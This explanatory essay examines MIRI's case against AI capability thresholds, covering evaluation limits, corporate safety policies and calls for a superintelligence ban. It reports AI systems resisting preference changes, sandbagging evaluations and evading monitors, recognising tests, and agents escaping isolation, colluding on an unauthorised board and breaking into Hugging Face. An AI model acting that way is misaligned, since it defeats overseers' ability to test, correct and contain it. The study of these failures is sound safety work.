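# MIRI's case that neither AI companies nor regulators can set safe capability thresholds

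## MIRI's call for an international halt and the argument of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack unaided, at which an AI developer or a regulator requires safeguards or a halt. To check whether a model has reached one, testers run evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Several leading AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies that tie specific safeguards to each threshold. OpenAI's framework has a top rating of "Critical", and Anthropic's uses numbered AI Safety Levels. Under such a policy, a company can keep building stronger models as long as its safeguards keep up with what the models can do.

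The company that built a model usually judges whether it has crossed a threshold. That company has a large financial interest in the answer, and many people who accept the idea of thresholds would rather have an outside body apply them. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests companies' models, is a candidate. But it tests them only on a voluntary basis, according to a guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank.

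The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, thinks it would not help much if regulators set AI capability thresholds instead of companies. It believes that nobody yet knows how capable a model can become before it is too dangerous to build, and that even an honest, well-funded regulator would know no more about this than the companies do. MIRI therefore asks governments to enforce a worldwide halt to AI development that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

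### From alignment research to policy

MIRI was founded in 2000 and spent most of its history on alignment, the technical problem of building AI far smarter than people without causing a catastrophe. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now wants to stop the AI industry, also helped start it. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, he introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of the AI company DeepMind, to their first major backer, the investor Peter Thiel.

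MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that its new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was plainly not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

MIRI's actual change of strategy, in 2023, was less resigned. Its leaders still thought the field very unlikely to solve alignment in time, but the release of ChatGPT had changed what people, including policymakers, were willing to discuss, and they now saw some chance that governments would act. In January 2024 the new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, set out three objectives. The policy objective was to increase the chance that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The communications objective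 was to explain MIRI's view of the situation to a broad audience. Research had the lowest priority and still included some alignment work, though MIRI had grown more pessimistic about it.

MIRI did not set a date or capability level at which the halt would end. It wants the halt to last until humanity's knowledge, and its justified confidence in that knowledge, have changed drastically, and until people can keep such systems away from malicious or careless actors. That could take a very long time. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think people should not attempt alignment at all at their current level of cognitive ability. They want humanity to first find ways to enhance human intelligence, for instance by running human minds on computers, and then leave alignment to those smarter people. Some supporters responded to the announcement by saying that such technology is many decades away.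 Another reader feared that MIRI would gain little political influence while discouraging people from doing technical research.

By the end of 2024, MIRI was telling donors that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research. It had spent the year hiring and training staff for new teams, including the Technical Governance Team, which studies what evaluations can show and how states could write and enforce an agreement to stop. MIRI is small for its aims, with projected spending of $5.6 million for 2024 and $6.5 to $7 million for 2025.

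### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares put the case to the general public in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth dies. They mean this literally. A largely sympathetic reviewer, in *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would change the claim only by adding "probably" before "dies".

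Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument from the claim that companies grow modern AI rather than design it. Engineers choose a structure and a body of data, and then an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers to improve the outputs. No one programs the resulting behaviour, and no one can read it off the numbers afterwards, so a company has only a poor understanding of the AI it produces, even though it knows its training procedure well.

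*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concludes from this that developers cannot specify an AI's goals. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals would produce the same good behaviour during training. The standard comparison is with evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food. Their descendants ended up liking sweetness, and once they had the chemistry, they invented sweeteners with no energy in them. A developer who trains a model to be helpful may likewise get a model that wants something that only accompanied helpfulness in training. The difference shows only when the model has options it lacked before.

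Could a developer not correct the goals later? The authors expect an AI to resist, because an AI whose goals change will no longer pursue the ones it has now. The book's online resources, extracted in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, cite an experiment from 2024 in which Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, resisted changes to its preferences. ("Corrigibility" is the field's word for an AI's willingness to accept correction.)

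None of this would be fatal if AI stayed at about the human level. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a long statement of the institute's position, gives reasons to think it will not. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal has limited the size of the human brain. In the board game Go, AI took about a year to go from never having beaten the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. If general ability grows like that, a threshold set near the human level gives little warning, since a model may be well past it by the time anyone has finished testing. Go is a favourable example for MIRI, though, because a program can play millions of games against itself and learn at once who won, which is possible in few other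 human activities. *The Problem* itself predicts that weaker AIs will show an odd mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, which suggests that general ability will pass the human level less abruptly.

The last step in the argument is that engineers cannot rely on trial and error to align an AI strong enough to overpower them. They can learn from failures in weaker AIs, but a failure in one this strong would leave nobody to learn from it. An alignment method therefore has to work the first time anyone tries it on such a system. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with space probes, which engineers cannot retrieve for repair after launch, and note that many probes have failed.

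These steps apply no matter who builds the model. A cautious company trains its models the same way a reckless one does, and so would a government laboratory in the United States or China. Having good intentions would not help any of them find out what goals a model has acquired.

Regulators face the same obstacle as AI companies. To set a threshold, a regulator has to know roughly how capable an AI must be to overpower people, and whether the developer's methods will still work beyond that point. MIRI argues that nobody knows either of these things. Evaluations do not provide the answers, since a model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. However, the conclusion that regulators cannot set safe thresholds is only as strong as the premise that they lack this knowledge. A regulator who knew only that some class of systems was far below the danger level could permit that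 class and forbid the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares propose something similar themselves.

### Eight chips and the cost of error

They would make it illegal to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips that cost around $30,000 each. Someone could keep a larger cluster if international inspectors could check that nobody used it to bring superintelligence closer.

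On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that humanity should not try to work out exactly how large a data centre can be before it becomes risky. They do not claim to know that nine chips are dangerous. They argue that everyone dies if the limit is too high, whereas a limit that is too low hampers a few people with interesting projects, who would have needed at least $270,000 to buy nine H100s anyway.

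This is an argument about expected loss. Let N be the harm of restricting people needlessly and E the harm of extinction. The strict limit is the better choice whenever the probability that the looser one leads to extinction is greater than N divided by E. Suppose that needless restriction did as much harm as a thousand deaths. With eight billion people alive, the strict limit would be the better choice at any probability above one in eight million. People can use this rule without locating the danger level or sharing MIRI's confidence, since much lower estimates of the risk are also far above one in eight million. MIRI puts the chance of extinction, without an aggressive policy response, at over 90%. The safety researcher Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and many experts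 put it nearer 10%.

The argument is weakest on the downsides of a halt. Limiting hobbyists to eight chips would do little harm, but *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also calls for a ban on research, because people could study existing language models, find more efficient algorithms and so get dangerous results from hardware under the limit. The downsides then include losing whatever medicine and science more advanced AI would have brought, and the dangers of enforcing the halt on unwilling states.

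The rule also has no natural stopping point. The reasoning that favours a threshold of eight chips over eighty also favours four over eight, and so on until the harm to ordinary computing becomes serious, which may happen fairly soon. The best consumer graphics cards probably perform within a factor of ten of an H100, though they have much less memory (16 gigabytes on Nvidia's RTX 5080, against 80 on the H100). The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on which chips the authorities count, and MIRI's draft agreement largely leaves that decision to a future technical body.

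### Objections and replies

William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement, criticized the idea of a single first try in his review of the book. He argued that AI progress has been gradual, with each generation of models only somewhat stronger than the last. In his view, researchers can study how weaker systems fail, fix the problems and apply the lessons to later ones, so the first system able to overpower people would be only a modest step beyond systems they had already studied closely. If he is right, thresholds make sense, because a developer can stop at each one and learn something that applies to the next.

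Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even if AI ability rises smoothly, there is still a line between AIs that could not win a conflict with their makers and AIs that could. They argue that an AI below the line has reason to behave well whatever its goals are, and that this reason disappears once it could win. Researchers could not survive their mistakes above the line, so they would have to rely on lessons learned below it.

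A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a LessWrong post, accepts that the two situations differ but argues that they might still be alike in the respects that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The commenter says MIRI's argument is too abstract to show that the risk of failure in the new conditions is high rather than low. This seems the best objection to the book. However, it does not show that the risk is low, and a regulator would need some reason to think it is before letting a company proceed.

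It also matters how much time people have to work with weaker systems before superintelligence arrives. Commenting on *The Problem* on LessWrong, one reader imagined three years of work with nearly human-level AI before anything was obviously superintelligent, and estimated that this would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. Another participant replied that nobody can model that period with much confidence, and that the real choice is between improving the odds within it and steering towards a pause. Even a threefold reduction in MIRI's 90% estimate would still leave a 30% risk.

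Other critics say the book offers too little evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who have themselves been accused of doing AI work that will destroy the world, treat the book as the closest thing to a canonical case for doom and say its title leads readers to expect a great deal of evidence. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds the book less coherent than the authors' earlier writing, with examples that do not quite make sense and premises they never fully explain.

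A commenter on the book's online resources makes a sharper version of the complaint. When a present-day model resists changes to its goals, the authors treat this as evidence for their theory. When a model accepts correction, a defender can dismiss it as too stupid to count, since the theory is about superintelligence. Someone who reasons in both ways can never discover that the theory is wrong. The objection is fair when applied to the Claude 3 Opus result, but it doesn't affect the argument about trial and error, because that argument does not rest on how current models behave.

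Some critics accept much of MIRI's account of the danger but reject its call for a halt. Bayesian Investor's *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* strongly supports MIRI's nearer-term proposal for an off switch. Under that proposal, governments would build the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI development before anyone calls a halt. But Bayesian Investor thinks a long halt would be expensive and risky, and puts more hope in strategies that do not need one.

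Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, want to slow AI development rather than stop it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that their plan would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year. Kokotajlo says the delay would give society time to work on the problems. But a managed slowdown requires someone to decide repeatedly whether the next step is safe enough to take, and MIRI argues that nobody can yet make that decision well.

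### The authors' review after a year

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), published on the book's anniversary, 16 September 2026, presents the year as movement towards the outcome the book had warned of. It begins with the coding agents of 2025, which automated software tasks that take hours, and then covers Anthropic's discovery in early 2026 that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. It next describes the agents that got loose inside OpenAI in May and were breaking into other companies, including Hugging Face, by July. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien complain that OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and that matters later proved much worse than its first announcements had implied. On 15 September, Soares had called for immediate action on such warning signs in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026).

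The events are evidence against the view that agents would not escape their developers' control. They also fit MacAskill's picture of gradual progress, since the systems that failed were too weak to do irreversible harm, and people investigated the failures afterwards. But the authors plainly doubt that companies and governments learn enough from such failures to act on them.

### Other advocates of prohibition

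Others have joined MIRI in calling for a ban. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain. More than 70 members of the British parliament asked Andy Burnham to support the British bill, proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government answered that a ban is not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

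Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI is among the most active advocates. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. His conclusion is close to MIRI's, but he relies more on expert opinion and the conduct of companies. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* opens by stating that top experts put the risk on a par with nuclear war. Bilge and Miotti (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, point to a report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous, shortly after the company said it could no longer rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in one of them. Without a prohibition, the company could rebuild the team or a regulator could take over its work, but MIRI's argument would apply to the rebuilt team as well.

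In the commentary RUSI published, the author argues that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition, because superintelligence that no one can control would strip every one of them of its sovereignty. The author wants Britain to ban development on its own soil first and then build a coalition, whereas MIRI focuses on an agreement among the major powers.

Tens of thousands of people have signed a late-2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, some of them for moral or religious reasons. In Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, says that the pursuit of superintelligence threatens the foundations of our common humanity. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls building it immoral and "completely unnecessary" as well as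 dangerous, and would rather have AI tools that cure diseases. Objections like these could remain even if the alignment problem were solved, whereas MIRI wants the halt to end once people understand how to build such systems safely and can keep them out of the wrong hands.

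## Why passing an evaluation does not show that a model is safe

MIRI's case against relying on evaluations rests mainly on two papers that Barnett and Thiergart published in late 2024. *Declare and Justify* sets out the assumptions that testers make and argues that developers should have to state and defend them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* builds on that paper and examines what tests can establish about the risk of a catastrophe.

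### What testers have to assume

To test a finished model, evaluators work out how it could cause a catastrophe, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. They cannot try out the weapon, so they write proxy tasks, such as questions about laboratory work, and try to get the model to do them. If it fails, they conclude that it could not help cause the catastrophe either. This conclusion holds only if they have thought of every serious threat and if a model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail in the real situation. It also depends on elicitation, which is their use of prompts, tools and extra training to bring out the model's full ability.

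Developers also want to know before they train the next model whether it will be dangerous. To predict this, they pick a precursor capability, a lesser ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. They test each model for the precursor, and if a model has it, they are supposed to stop development or deployment until they have taken precautions. The assumptions about threats, proxy tasks and elicitation must then also hold for models that have not been trained yet. Developers must further assume that a precursor exists, that they can measure it, that it appears before the dangerous capability, and that it appears early enough for them to notice and respond.

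Even listing all the threats is hard. A language model also trained on genomic data might identify a biological danger that no human expert has thought of, so nobody would have written a test for it.

### Lower bounds without upper bounds

Suppose C is a model's true ability at some dangerous task, E is the ability it shows in an evaluation, and T is the level at which it becomes dangerous. A model cannot show an ability it lacks, so E is never greater than C. If E is above T, then C is too, and the model has the dangerous ability. If E is below T, C could still be on either side of T. To prove the model safe, the tester needs to know that C exceeds E by at most some number G, and that E + G is still below T. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can supply G, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have brought out everything a model can do.

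MIRI's main example comes from computer security. In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests of finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 at exploiting buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, pointed out that the test gave the model a whole source file and required an immediate answer, with no written reasoning. They built Naptime, a system that let the same model reason at length, run code, use a debugger and check its answers. With Naptime, the model scored 0.71 on a single attempt and 1.00 when it had ten.

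MIRI's paper describes the 0.05 as the share of vulnerabilities that the model exploited, which is not quite right because the test gives partial credit. When Glazunov and Brand reran the original prompt, every success was partial. This makes the example more striking, since the model did not fully solve any problem in those reruns but got a perfect score once it had better tools.

Extra attempts do not explain the jump. With the original prompt and twenty tries, GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.20, about the same as the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.19. With Naptime and twenty tries, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00. A safety margin based on GPT-3.5 Turbo's shortfall would have been far too small for GPT-4 Turbo. Even Naptime left some ability hidden. Adding one sentence that told the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it raised the score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash from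 0.26 to 0.72.

Scores can also be too high. In another part of the benchmark, many problems had an easy solution that the test's designers had not intended, and GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55 once Glazunov and Brand removed it. They also thought that models needed substantial progress before they could help much with professional security research, where much of the work is finding the right place to look. Models have since made a great deal of that progress, but a high score still shows that a model is dangerous only if the proxy tasks closely match the real ones.

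### Why misuse is easier to test for than misalignment

For misuse risk, the risk that people use a model to do harm, evaluators need to know only how much ability an attacker could get out of the model (A), not C. If the evaluators are better at elicitation than any attacker, A is at most E, and a score below T does show that attackers cannot use the model for that purpose.

Evaluators can have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training, or the means to train it further on the dangerous task. They lose these advantages if attackers steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believe determined states could already do this, and they also doubt that evaluators can match a state's specialists. They think today's tests fall well short of what misuse evaluations require, though better tests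 could in principle meet the standard.

MIRI is more pessimistic about misalignment risk, the risk that a model acting on its own pursues goals its makers did not intend. This risk depends on the abilities the model can use when it acts for itself, which may exceed what any human has got out of it. A misaligned model might also do badly on tests on purpose to avoid restrictions. Testers can train a model to do its best on tasks where they know the right answer, but nobody can write a training example for a type of security flaw that no human has discovered. Testers can also give a model a chance to misbehave when it appears to be unobserved. If it misbehaves, they have learned something important, but good behaviour proves little if the model suspects it is being tested.

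An evaluation can also come too late. If a model turns out to be useful to criminals, the company can decline to release it, but a misaligned model could do harm inside the company, during training or internal use, before anyone has run the final tests.

### How much warning a precursor gives

When precursor testing works, the company detects the precursor ability and puts safeguards in place before any model has the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The tests may be so far apart that both abilities appear between one test and the next, or a single improvement may produce both at once, leaving no warning.

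How much warning a precursor ability gives depends on how much more effective compute the dangerous ability needs. Suppose a company increases its training compute fourfold each year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given ability to a third each year. If that trend continues, the company's effective compute grows twelvefold a year. If the dangerous ability needs five times as much effective compute as the precursor, the warning lasts log 5 / log 12 of a year, or nearly eight months. A company that tests every six months might find the precursor almost six months late and have about two months left to act. If the dangerous ability needs only three times as much, the warning lasts a little over five months,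 and tests six months apart can miss that period entirely.

Companies can test more often, including partway through training. But to work out how often is enough, they need to know the size of the gap between the two abilities before they have ever seen the dangerous one, and no testing schedule helps if the two appear together.

### Models that hold back and models that recognise tests

Researchers have since tested whether evaluators would notice a model that underperforms on purpose, known as sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Britain's AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. A second team had 160 person-hours to find those two. It identified one, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three normal models. In a further 80 person-hours, when it was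 also allowed to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

In the same study, training on a single correct answer from the test was enough to restore the full performance of both underperforming models. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score after training does not prove that a model had been underperforming, though this may not matter to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do. Training on examples from other tests did not work, and Taylor and colleagues caution that models trained to underperform may be easier to correct than models that do so in pursuit of their own goals. The method also requires someone who knows a correct answer, which is why MIRI expects it to fail for superhuman abilities.

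A current commercial model can also hide what it can do. OpenAI reports that when its researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform in evaluations without the monitors catching it. This does not show whether the model would do so unprompted.

A model that holds back only in tests must be able to recognise them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Their measure is roughly the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. The researchers asked the models directly, so the scores do not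 show how often models consider unprompted whether a session is a test.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports findings from researchers who looked for signs of test recognition in a model's internal activity. They found these signs in about 26% of the problems in a standard coding test and 16% in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations.

It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. The difference may have another cause, since an obvious hazard could both make a task look like a test and make the model more careful. In one episode, the model wrote that the scene was a simulated evaluation and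 that refusing might be the correct response, then carried out the operator's instruction.

Experiments that change the model's awareness directly are better evidence. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less inclined to mention being in a test. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave when it had the opportunity. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), other researchers who tried something similar found that the size and direction of the effect varied by model. Anthropic says that the newer Claude Sonnet 5 can largely tell evaluations from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

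The modest effects of recognising a test on how present models behave give some reassurance about tests of those models. But they are weak evidence about a model with hidden goals, which would have a stronger reason to behave differently when it recognised a test.

### What an outside evaluator can and cannot fix

An independent evaluator does not have the company's conflict of interest but still has to use the same kinds of test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Independence was useful here, since a company with a launch date might have been tempted to publish a favourable result, but the evaluator still did not know whether the model was safe.

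Outsiders may know less about a model than the company does. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's safeguards flagged some of the prompts that independent testers gave Claude Fable 5. Depending on how the testers reached the model, either it refused to answer or an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. In some cases testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

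Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft agreement, apply the point about ignorance to governments. They list tight regulation and licensing among the alternatives to a halt, but briefly dismiss them because nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". This does not quite answer the case for licensing, since a licensing body can refuse a model a licence without knowing how to align it. The real difficulty is knowing which models to refuse.

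MIRI also responds to the objection that governments could wait and pause later. It argues that governments should set conservative limits early because the field cannot reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which is more invasive. A model that could do AI research might also find more efficient algorithms, which would weaken restrictions on hardware. Meanwhile, chips would spread, and states might build secret facilities.

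These are good reasons to oppose a regulator that keeps granting licences until a test goes wrong, but not one that refuses everything above a low limit. The draft agreement itself includes something like a licence, since inspectors have to approve medium-sized training runs. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement's technical body may also evaluate new models to update the limits on training.

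### Audits, red lines and safety margins

Barnett and Thiergart want companies to keep testing, and admit that they have no adequate answer to what would make AI safe instead. They recommend that outside auditors get the same access as the developer, including the best available tools and versions of the model without safety training. The auditors could test a model first, let the developer run its own tests, and then review the developer's tests and follow up.

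They also want conservative red lines. A company whose model reaches one would stop development at least until it can make a principled case for safety. Because tests miss abilities, the lines have to be much lower than they would if tests were reliable. The two researchers warn that a company under commercial pressure will look for a quick fix, or argue that the science is too immature to justify stopping. *Declare and Justify* goes further and proposes that regulators halt development whenever a developer cannot justify the assumptions behind its tests, even if no test has found a danger.

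Others who see the same weaknesses would rather improve the tests. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, says that capability evaluations are "not on track" for the role people expect of them, and wants more demanding ones. Google DeepMind is more optimistic in its 2025 paper on its approach to AI safety. It expects AI capabilities to grow without large sudden jumps relative to computing power and research effort, which would let developers test repeatedly, leave a safety margin and strengthen their safeguards in time.

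This point has some merit, because safety decisions rarely require proof. If evaluators think a model has a 50% chance of having a dangerous ability, and their tests would detect that ability 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 9%. A different, independent test could lower it further. Barnett and Thiergart are therefore too dismissive when they write that evaluations provide no strong evidence that an ability is absent. But if the model might be holding back, and the tests would detect the ability only 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 41%. Repeating the test adds little, because a model that hid the ability once will probably hide it again. Nobody knows which of these detection rates is closer to the truth. Taylor and colleagues say that their experiments, with ten models and one team of testers, are too few to estimate a detection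 rate.

Margins and repeated testing therefore seem reasonable for misuse risk. Companies can study how much scores have risen after release as users found better prompts and tools, and set the margin accordingly, though the Naptime result suggests it would have to be very wide. This record is much less useful for misalignment risk, because past tests underestimated models mostly through clumsy testing, and those errors don't show how much a model could deliberately conceal.

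Repeated assessment can at least lead a company to revise its estimate of a risk. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations made the company less certain, but it still released Claude Fable 5.1.

MIRI's own recommendations are also hard to apply. To choose a conservative red line, a regulator needs some idea of how much the tests miss, and Barnett and Thiergart concede that it may be uncertain what counts as conservative enough. A strict rule to stop whenever the assumptions are unjustified would stop almost everything, since they believe that nobody can currently justify the assumptions about misalignment. A workable rule has to exempt models that are too weak to need the tests, and a regulator cannot use those same tests to decide which models are exempt. MIRI's draft agreement uses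 training compute to decide this.

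## What happened when models reached the thresholds of companies and governments

Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have each had to decide how to handle a model that might have reached one of their capability thresholds, and governments have begun to apply their own. If MIRI is right, these companies and governments should have struggled to tell when a model had become dangerous. Defenders of thresholds would expect them to have taken useful action anyway.

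### Anthropic's safeguards and its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

In May 2025 Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached one of the company's own capability thresholds. The threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or similar weapons. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 could do this, but it still applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards when it released the model. These include classifiers that automatically filter dangerous requests and tighter security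 for the model's weights. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to treat doubt about a test as a reason for caution. Anthropic did so in this case, but it added safeguards rather than stopping.

Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard on 14 May, shortly before applying it, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explains in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards) was more likely to cause this than a theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic itself chose the threshold, the safeguards and when to change them.

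Anthropic's tests had also fallen short of its own rules. Its 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer between the models tested and the dangerous level, to allow for further scaling. Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can supply this kind of margin, and Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the right one. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that its evaluations in one area were not designed to establish the buffer. Some evaluations also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason in writing, an omission that had helped hide GPT-4 Turbo's hacking ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

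By February 2026 the company was having similar trouble with its threshold for automated AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but said that this was getting harder to establish with confidence and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage.

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version lists the strictest measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

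Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. It will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own precautions are weaker than theirs. Anthropic has not promised to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, though it says it would strongly consider a pause in cases beyond these two.

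Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He noted that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The original wording gives the commenter some support. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that its system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when safety procedures fall behind. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers have concluded that any AI company's safety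 commitments are worthless.

The rewrite is good evidence against relying on voluntary promises, but it only partly supports MIRI's case against regulators. Competition would matter much less if one authority held every company to the same rules, and Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers. But Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and a regulator that took over the policy would have to solve the same problem.

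Anthropic says its threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research automation plausibly doubles the rate of AI progress. If more compute and better algorithms normally multiply effective compute by nine in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one and multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. In July 2026 Anthropic added that the second test is not met if AI dramatically speeds up progress but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall rate constant.

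### Harm during an evaluation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Those agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation calculated their scores.

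OpenAI had not rated any of its models "Critical" in cybersecurity at the time, and its most capable models were rated "High", one level below. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model rated High in cybersecurity to have protections against misuse before outside release, and protections against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI had foreseen that a model able to escape its test environment could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. But OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

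The break-in supports Barnett and Thiergart's warning that an evaluation can come too late, since the harm happened during the test. It also shows that eliciting a model's full ability can be dangerous, because testers switch off safeguards to do it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI's agents escaped at least three times in three weeks while safeguards were deliberately low. An outside evaluator running the same test with the same weak isolation would have faced the same danger.

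OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation and monitoring. It says the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. That may be true, but it is little reassurance about models that companies are still testing.

### The first models rated Critical

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to "halt further development" at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

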